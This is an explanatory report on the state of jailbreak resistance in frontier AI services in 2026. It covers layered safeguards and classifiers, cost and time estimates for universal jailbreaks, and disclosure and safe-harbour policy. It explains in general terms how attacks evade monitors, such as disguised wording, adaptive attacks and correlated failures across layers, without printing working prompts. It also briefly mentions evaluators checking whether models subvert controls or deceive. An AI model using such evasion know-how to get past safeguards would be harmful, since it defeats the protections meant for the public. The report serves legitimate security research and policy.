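OpenAI tested whether the modified model reached its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats. Its safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach that level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also found that on most biology tests, at least one other open model was already about as good. It released gpt-oss in August 2025.

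This test is much better than counting refusals, and few outsiders could have run it because it used OpenAI's own training methods. If anything, it overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk, since OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models to find out how dangerous they could be.

But if every developer compares its new model with existing open ones and accepts a little more danger each time, the result can be a large increase that no single decision caused. The test also measures only what attackers could do in 2025, and the weights will still be available when people have better training methods and tools.

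### What open models cannot show

A company that keeps its model closed can still learn from this research. If its staff try hard to retrain the model for a dangerous task and fail, that failure is better evidence that the model lacks the ability than a perfect record of refusals would be. Such tests also help the company estimate what a thief could do with stolen weights.

Researchers learn much less from open weights about how well an entire commercial service resists misuse. A service may combine the model's refusals with classifiers, monitoring of behaviour across many conversations, and checks on who holds an account. Researchers can attach an open classifier to an open model and study how the two work together, but commercial providers keep most of their own components secret.

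How safeguards work together can matter more than how strong each one is. Suppose an attack gets past a model's refusals 10% of the time, and a separate classifier misses 10% of harmful exchanges. If the two failures are unrelated, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. If the same disguise gets past both, it could succeed 10% of the time. An experiment on an open model can estimate only how often the attack gets past the refusals, and only if the open model resembles the closed one.

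Account controls also distinguish hosted services from downloaded models. An attacker can make a million attempts on a downloaded model in private, but a service records each attempt, and the provider may close the account after the first few. An attack that works once in 10,000 tries is therefore a serious threat to an open model's refusals but may be impractical against a well-monitored service, unless the attacker can keep opening new accounts or develop the attack elsewhere. Testing whether an attacker can do so requires attacking the service itself.

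## Tests of deployed models: the state of jailbreak resistance

In 2026, researchers attacked deployed services directly and found large differences between companies. A standard set of techniques jailbroke two leading models for less than $300 each. Two other models resisted the whole set, but government experts who could adapt their attacks still jailbroke one of them, often within hours.

### The layers around a hosted model

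OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how a service can stop a harmful request at several points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's most capable model in July, the layers were:

1. Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down dangerous requests.
2. Activation classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a pattern that often precedes harmful content, the service pauses the answer until a separate check has cleared or blocked it.
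3. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and sends them to a slower model, which reasons about OpenAI's policy and blocks high-risk answers.
4. Account enforcement deals with behaviour over time. OpenAI can restrict or ban an account whose conversations add up to a dangerous pattern, or prompt its owner to apply for vetted access.

Companies use several layers of safeguards because each tends to fail on different attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety-testing nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that disguised wording often gets past a filter that reads only text. A classifier that reads activations can be harder to fool, because it uses the model's internal representation of what it is writing. The report also recommends monitoring the model's reasoning, which may show that it is about to comply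 even when the visible answer hides this.

OpenAI tested its monitoring system on deliberately difficult examples, and the system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, which gives the system many chances to detect it. If the system had an independent 19.4% chance of missing each of just five harmful exchanges, it would miss all five about once in 3,600 attempts.

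This arithmetic doesn't hold for a universal jailbreak, because a method that works on one exchange will probably work on the next. OpenAI therefore worries much more about universal jailbreaks than about those that work for a single task.

Monitors also let a company relax the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's tests without the monitors, the share of the most severe biology requests that the model handled safely fell from 95.8% with GPT-5.5 to 94.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless biology requests that it did not refuse rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. This is a good trade-off for scientists, provided the monitors catch most of the harmful requests that the model now lets through.

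### Constitutional classifiers and their cost

Anthropic began using constitutional classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It trains them on many examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. When staff learn of a new danger, they can revise the list and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones.

In the original design, one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the model writes it, so the service can cut off a harmful answer partway through. Both classifiers make mistakes and need computing power. In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the classifiers increased the share of ordinary traffic that the service refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

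In January 2026, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues described a redesign that needed far less computing. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The system used about a fortieth of the computing of their baseline, a classifier that examined whole exchanges, and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

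Those figures come from before Fable 5, whose safeguards intervened much more often, in just under 5% of sessions at launch. (The percentages are not directly comparable, because one session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects.) Cybersecurity is a particularly expensive subject to police, since defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Anthropic sorts such requests into four groups:

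| Group | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, or analysing logs after an attack | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

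Anthropic calls the blocks in the last two groups a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, which makes it harder for an attacker to disguise a dangerous request as an innocent one. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its previous models. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are blocked most. Most customers may never trigger the classifiers, while a security team responding to a break-in may trigger them repeatedly, as Hugging Face's did with the leading US models in July.

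### How testers measure resistance

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack gets a harmful answer. It depends heavily on which requests the testers choose and how they grade the answers. It is also a poor measure of how well a model resists a patient attacker, who can keep trying.

Testers can instead record how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. This is closer to what a defender wants to know, but the result depends on the expert's skill, luck and knowledge of the system. A beginner might need months to find an attack that takes a specialist seven hours, or might never find it.

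FAR.AI compares models under the same conditions by estimating the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. The estimate is roughly the price of one attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts needed to test each candidate jailbreak and the number of candidates tried before one works. A company that halved its prices would halve the estimated cost of breaking its model, even if the safeguards stayed the same. FAR.AI also assumes that the attacker already has its software, and leaves out the cost of replacing banned accounts.

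None of these measures shows how much damage a jailbreak could do. Anthropic's draft severity scale, which it developed with partners in its Glasswing programme, runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else knew about the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

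### From ten minutes to seven hours

The clearest evidence that safeguards have improved comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's experts tried to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the first model, using a technique that was already public. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

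Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the improvement was far from general. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works on the Institute's attacks, described one model that took about five hours to break on biological requests but only about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. Even among the newest models, some companies' models took about 30 minutes to break, while others took about five hours. The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

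Later results show no sign of a second 40-fold improvement. The Decoder reported that the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, released in 2026. That jailbreak concerned cyberattacks rather than biology, so the two times aren't directly comparable. But both suggest that a skilled team could still break a well-defended model in about a working day.

The Institute tested whether more intelligent models are better at resisting attacks without extra protection, using data from a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$).

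Davies noted that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but attributed most of the progress to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and training. A more capable model can be easier to attack if its monitor is too weak to follow the conversation. GPQA is a narrow measure of capability, and these data are from 2025, but the 2026 comparisons between companies fit Davies's explanation.

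### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. It collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which its software could combine into more than 100 million attacks. It tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced specialist.

FAR.AI first tested each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If a combination worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, FAR.AI tested it on 24 more, and if it met that threshold again, on the full set of 72. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

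| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated minimum $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated minimum $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the specialist's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones, even though the specialist had not tailored them to any particular model. This is the more worrying result, because someone who knew which techniques usually worked would hardly have needed to search for a universal jailbreak.

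Biology was the exception, because random search found no universal jailbreak in that domain for any of the four models. This fits the UK Institute's finding that companies defend biology best. FAR.AI overlooked the biology result when it wrote in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain.

The dollar figures also change with the method. The $58 is FAR.AI's total spending on random attacks against Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For the cyber domain alone, the announcement gives a cost of $24 and describes the domain as Grok's weakest. A stricter estimate in the full report accounts for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably. By that estimate, the cyber cost is $206, the highest of the four domains in which FAR.AI broke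 Grok. The ranking of the companies is much more reliable than the prices, as it stayed the same under every change Timm and colleagues made to their assumptions.

The counts are probably too low. Three automated graders judged whether each answer was compliant, relevant and detailed enough, and an answer had to satisfy all three. People checked a sample of 600 answers and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, below the 75% threshold.

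This is unlikely to have hidden many failures in the two strongest models. In the same check, people examined 100 random answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found no successful jailbreaks. FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers from Grok and Gemini were accurate, so a universal jailbreak in its table means that a model reliably gave detailed answers to harmful requests, but not necessarily that those answers would produce a working weapon.

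Even so, the difference is large. FAR.AI attributes the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and argues that attackers can move from a well-defended model to a weaker one.

### Why an unsuccessful search gives only a lower bound

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had no successful cases from which to calculate an average cost. It instead used a statistical rule to estimate the minimum cost.

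Suppose that a share $p$ of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that $n$ random combinations include none of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share that an unsuccessful search leaves reasonably plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 combinations, $p$ is about 0.3%. If the true share were that high, an attacker choosing at random would need about 333 tries on average to find a combination that worked. FAR.AI gets its minimum of $14,200 by combining this kind of limit with the cost of testing each combination.

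The minimum therefore depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tested. If it had tested 10,000 without success, the same method would have given a minimum about ten times as high, although the models would have been no safer. A share of 0.3% would also amount to 300,000 jailbreaks among 100 million combinations.

More importantly, the calculation covers only the kind of attack FAR.AI tested, which was fixed in advance and included at most a scripted follow-up message. FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust each attempt based on the previous response, because running them against every model would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. An attacker with a good adaptive method might therefore spend far less than $14,200.

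### Jailbreaks of the models that passed

Tests of GPT-5.5 show how much the kind of attack matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested the model at the end of June, but the UK Institute's experts had earlier found one in six hours. Their jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times between the two tests, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system. The Institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

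GPT-5.6 Sol went through more testing before its release than any earlier OpenAI model. The company used over 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and four private organisations attacked the model for more than a month. OpenAI says it fixed everything they found. With the safeguards on, the best attack from OpenAI's own automated search initially got the model to solve 10% of the tasks on CyberGym, the test of finding software flaws. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none under the same attack.

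The UK Institute nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some remained effective throughout long tasks, such as finding a flaw and developing an exploit for it. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Unlike a criminal, the Institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need longer to find the same weaknesses. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, but this does not contradict the Institute's success, because FAR.AI tested the model a few days after launch, with the latest fixes in place, and did not use adaptive attacks.

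*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 3, 2026) said that a universal jailbreak had drawn cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol. This may have been one of the Institute's jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-wrote its leaderboard report, so at least one of the people behind the test did not take its result to mean that the model was secure.

The reports about Fable 5 are less serious but harder to sort out. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered a hacker's claim to have broken the model shortly after its launch. Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. The security firm 0DIN blames the hacker's claim for the government order that led to the model's withdrawal, whereas Anthropic blames the report by Amazon researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the jailbreak behind the order narrow and "alleged".

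FAR.AI's leaderboard counts a jailbreak only if it succeeds on three quarters of a domain's requests, so a narrow jailbreak would not have counted. FAR.AI also tested Fable 5 two weeks after its return, when Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks the Amazon technique. The test is therefore good evidence about the strengthened service, but not about the version the government restricted in June.

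0DIN ran its collection of known jailbreaks against three successive Claude models. Of these, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5 before the withdrawal cut that test short. Because the last test was incomplete, the fall from 130 to 91 is better evidence of progress than the Fable 5 count. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, so most of 0DIN's 91 were probably narrower or less reliable.

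*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) helps explain how a model can resist FAR.AI's attacks and still be vulnerable. It tested both models with four kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and had a panel of three other models check each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Attempts to disguise a request in a fixed way nearly always failed, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses.

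### How much ability survives a jailbreak

A jailbreak is less useful if it makes the model's answers worse. Disguising a request in a complicated way can confuse the model, and researchers call the resulting loss of performance the "jailbreak tax". If the tax were large, a company could count it as one more layer of protection.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance five Claude models lose when jailbroken (the "jailbreak tax"). They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, to five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

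The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average when jailbroken, while the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference arose because Opus could decode some disguised requests that Haiku could not. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its performance under jailbreaks made with this method.

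Jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets of questions. On four of them, it scored within a few points of Opus 4.5 without a jailbreak, which was less than three months older. With an average jailbreak, an attacker was therefore behind the frontier by a little less than the usual lag of open-weight models. For these questions, a jailbroken closed model could still have been more useful than an open-weight one.

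The tax was larger for questions that required more reasoning. Across all models, the loss averaged 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on a biology test that mainly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment, Opus 4.6 had to carry out a task instead of answering questions, and some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. This might have meant that jailbreaks are much less useful for cyberattacks, which require long sequences of actions.

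OpenAI's results count against that hope. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of CyberGym tasks under the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, and 83.6% without it. The jailbreaks that the UK Institute found also appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Disguising a request clumsily can evidently ruin the model's work on a long task, but an attacker needs only one jailbreak that avoids this. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, therefore advise companies not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

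### From July to December

These test results go out of date quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models that passed FAR.AI's test, most recently with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A model's good result may not hold for its successor, partly because companies have to retrain activation classifiers for each new model.

Jailbreak resistance can change unevenly between versions of a model, as it did with SpaceXAI's Grok. FAR.AI's specialist found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer version had about as many as the older one, or more.

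Anthropic also reported mixed results for the models it released at the start of September. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5, and Anthropic's safety instructions improved its behaviour in the company's own chat service. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's own refusals had become slightly less reliable, so preventing misuse depends more on the safeguards around it.

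Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the version available to the public. This is reassuring about the worst case, since critical is the top level of Anthropic's draft scale, but it doesn't rule out a jailbreak one level down, which could still give an attacker substantial help. The statement also covers only what Anthropic had found by then. In November, the UK AI Security Institute published a case study of how the choice of attacks can make tests of monitors misleading. A company that tests its own safeguards usually chooses the attacks itself.

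## Who may test closed models, and on what terms

Outsiders who want to choose the attacks themselves need access to a model and permission to attack it. Anyone can open an ordinary account, but developers' usage policies forbid probing for harmful answers. The other routes include permission but are open to fewer people, and each has its own rules about publication.

| Route | Who qualifies | What they may test | What they may publish |
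|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Anyone who accepts the terms | Normal use; jailbreaking breaks the rules | No secrecy agreement, but the company may close the account or take legal action |
| Biology bounties (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Applicants the company accepts | Universal jailbreaks on a fixed set of questions | Almost nothing without the company's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing |
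| Researcher programmes | Evaluators the developer invites | Sometimes a version without guardrails | Varies; the developer may have to approve the text |
| Government institutes | Official testers, mainly in the US and UK | Models and safeguards before release | The UK institute publishes results and some methods |
| Embedded assessors | Staff of a few chosen organisations | Internal systems, sometimes within a narrow scope | Their own reports, after the company's redactions |

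### Bounties and secrecy

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted applicants get free access to a model with the company's current classifiers. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which lets them say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They may not discuss a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

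OpenAI has a similar programme. In July, it turned its temporary GPT-5.5 bounty into a permanent private one and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI 2026). Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA. The NDA described in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

In their August review, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that researchers have few places to report a jailbreak, that NDAs are too broad, and that developers grade the severity of reports using rubrics nobody else can see. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for OpenAI and governments. They would probably benefit from the paid, year-round programmes they propose, but they also know the system from experience. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about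 a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's review, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, if they have such programmes at all. Google says that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools, a thumbs-down button and a form for unlawful content, and neither let them describe how a jailbreak worked. They also dispute Google's premise, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Even if a full repair does take years, Google could accept detailed reports without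 promising a quick fix.

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form on which anyone could submit a biological jailbreak, so the claim that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report one is too strong, at least for Anthropic. But Anthropic did not say on that page whether it would reply or when the sender could publish.

The complaint about NDAs is better founded. Secrecy before a fix keeps a working jailbreak away from criminals. There seems to be less reason for a researcher to stay silent afterwards, or for the agreement to leave it unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers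 at any time. Broad NDAs may also be driving away good testers, though the evidence is a handful of online comments.

### Cyber jailbreaks and the severity scale

After the government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies.

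Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure more than risk, because Anthropic had just lost access to its own market over a cyber jailbreak. A better reason for part of the difference is that defenders can repair a software flaw once they know about it, but nobody can protect people in the same way from a published recipe for a pathogen. That justifies keeping biological answers secret, but it doesn't explain why researchers cannot say that they found a biological jailbreak and that Anthropic fixed it.

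The June order also showed little agreement about severity. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), contrasts Anthropic's description of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" with the administration's emphasis on its "highly credible trusted partner". Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's findings, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the prompts were designed to support defensive work. Software companies have a common scoring system for such disputes.

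Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework is meant to give AI developers a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools gets level 0, whatever its other qualities. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the scores on all four of Anthropic's criteria to get a provisional level, which the assessor may then raise but not lower. According to Anthropic, the assessor may raise the level if a single output is dangerous enough to require a response by itself, if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others.

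A jailbreak of a closed model can become less severe as open-weight models improve, because other widely available models count among an attacker's existing tools. Severity also depends on a score for how easily an attacker can find the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore make it more severe, which is a fair reason to delay publication, but it also means a company can hold the score down by keeping the researcher quiet.

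The rule against lowering a level prevents one kind of favourable grading, but the company can still choose low scores at the start. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals. CNAS would have CAISI (the US government's testing centre) and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and grade it. The scale CNAS proposes also covers whether a jailbreak keeps working throughout a long autonomous task, which matters a lot in hacking. Government grading would remove the company's conflict of interest, but CNAS would also have officials authorise publication, so a researcher could need the government's permission to publish instead of the company's.

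### Invited, official and embedded testers

Organisations that developers invite can see much more than bounty hunters can. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without guardrails. But METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the resulting post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it.

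Government testers have a stronger position because companies want their approval. Anthropic has promised US agencies that it will tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that they can test these independently. The public does not always see the test results directly. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong, but this is weaker evidence than a report from CAISI itself would be.

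Embedded assessors work inside a company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic expects evaluators to have relevant expertise and hold no equity in the company. Anthropic can require redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them.

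Those redactions can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and had the right to say whether they depended on the missing evidence. By contrast, METR's earlier study of four developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, stated that it had no important redactions beyond those marked.

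OpenAI's pilot is narrower. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has a six-week project. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both contrast the pilot with chief executive Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz still welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work.

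Much of this work concerns problems other than jailbreaks. Apollo is looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. But embedded staff can also find out whether anyone at the company noticed a jailbreak, while someone with an ordinary account can show only that it worked. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how its staff respond to an alarm.

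### The proposal for a safe harbour

Most independent researchers have no such invitation. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues introduced an open letter in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, asking companies to protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. In return, researchers would protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The protection would apply even if the findings exposed the company to criticism.

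The accompanying paper examined the policies and practices of seven leading developers. None gave outside researchers comprehensive protection, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

There is less evidence about how often researchers face consequences for testing. Stanford HAI says that companies often block research through restrictive terms or by suspending people who report flaws, but it gives no count. In a talk called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a supporter of the proposal said that researchers feared losing their accounts, which had happened "in many companies and cases", and hurting their chances of getting a job. The speaker based this on conversations with researchers, not a survey. The fear is plausible, but these sources don't show how much research it has prevented.

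The idea has since gained supporters but little legal force. In March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), written on behalf of 34 authors, repeated the call for protections and also called for shared reporting systems. In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, extending a framework it had introduced in 2022. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes the safe harbour as giving testers clear authorisation and legal protection.

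A company still has to promise not to sue, and the wording of that promise affects who can rely on it. In its May 2026 security bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to sue people who, in its "sole determination", research vulnerabilities in good faith. The policy excludes jailbreaks from the bounty but invites people to report them by email, so a jailbreak researcher could not be sure the promise applied.

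US law does not settle the matter either. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reports that the Copyright Office and the Justice Department acknowledged the gap in legal protection for AI research, but researchers got no exemption. Depending on their methods, they may still risk liability under the copyright rules against bypassing digital locks or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law.

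### Borrowing from software security

Software researchers and companies argued over similar questions for years before many of them accepted coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately, everyone keeps it secret for a limited period while the affected companies prepare a fix, and the researcher can then publish. If the flaw affects several companies, a neutral body can tell them all and agree on a publication date with them, as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988. Because the period is limited, no company can suppress a finding indefinitely, whereas the NDAs for the biology bounties set no time limit on secrecy.

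In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to bring this system to AI. They compared 12 existing ways to report flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's bounty form had 7 fields, while a form run by the security organisation MITRE had 53. The team found that many AI researchers did not know which channels existed, and saw little sign that developers shared reports with competitors.

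Having to report a flaw to each organisation separately is a serious problem when a jailbreak works on several models. Anthropic asks people to send a separate report to each affected organisation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Their tool, also called FLARE-AI, uses one form with six required fields. The researcher first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to possess. The tool directs people with such material to the proper authorities instead of accepting a report. For other flaws, it produces a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests recipients, but the researcher decides who gets it. One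 possible recipient is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which says its experts will review such reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

FLARE-AI began in July as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and it cannot make a company respond to them. Its developers had tested early versions with security researchers but had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster fixes.

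The software model of disclosure fits jailbreaks imperfectly. A software company can often fix a flaw by correcting the code, and users who install the correction are safe from it. A language model learns the boundary between acceptable and harmful requests from examples, and CNAS points out that no model learns it perfectly. A variant of the Amazon technique might still work despite Anthropic's new classifier. If researchers have to wait for a complete fix before publishing, they may never publish. A set publication deadline is better, provided the researcher can leave out the working prompts.

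Deciding whom to warn is also harder for jailbreaks than for software flaws. When several products share faulty code, a coordinator can often find them by searching for that code. A jailbreak may work on models from companies that share nothing, so someone has to test it on each model. Researchers need not delay publication long on account of open-weight models, however, because people who have the weights don't need a jailbreak.

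### How much access jailbreak research needs

The strongest argument for letting anyone test closed models is that it helps find new jailbreaks. A company cannot predict who will find the next one, and criminals will look for it without permission. Vetting also excludes people who refuse to sign an NDA or whom the company dislikes. Jailbreak researchers need an ordinary account, permission to probe the model, and a safe harbour. They rarely need to train a competing model on its outputs, so their work does not justify the unrestricted access that the argument from distillation requires.

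Researchers should also be able to publicly compare companies' safeguards without the companies' approval, because otherwise the company with the worst safeguards could refuse. FAR.AI compared four deployed models without access to their internals, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that it withheld some attacks. Researchers can evidently publish a useful ranking without revealing everything an attacker would need.

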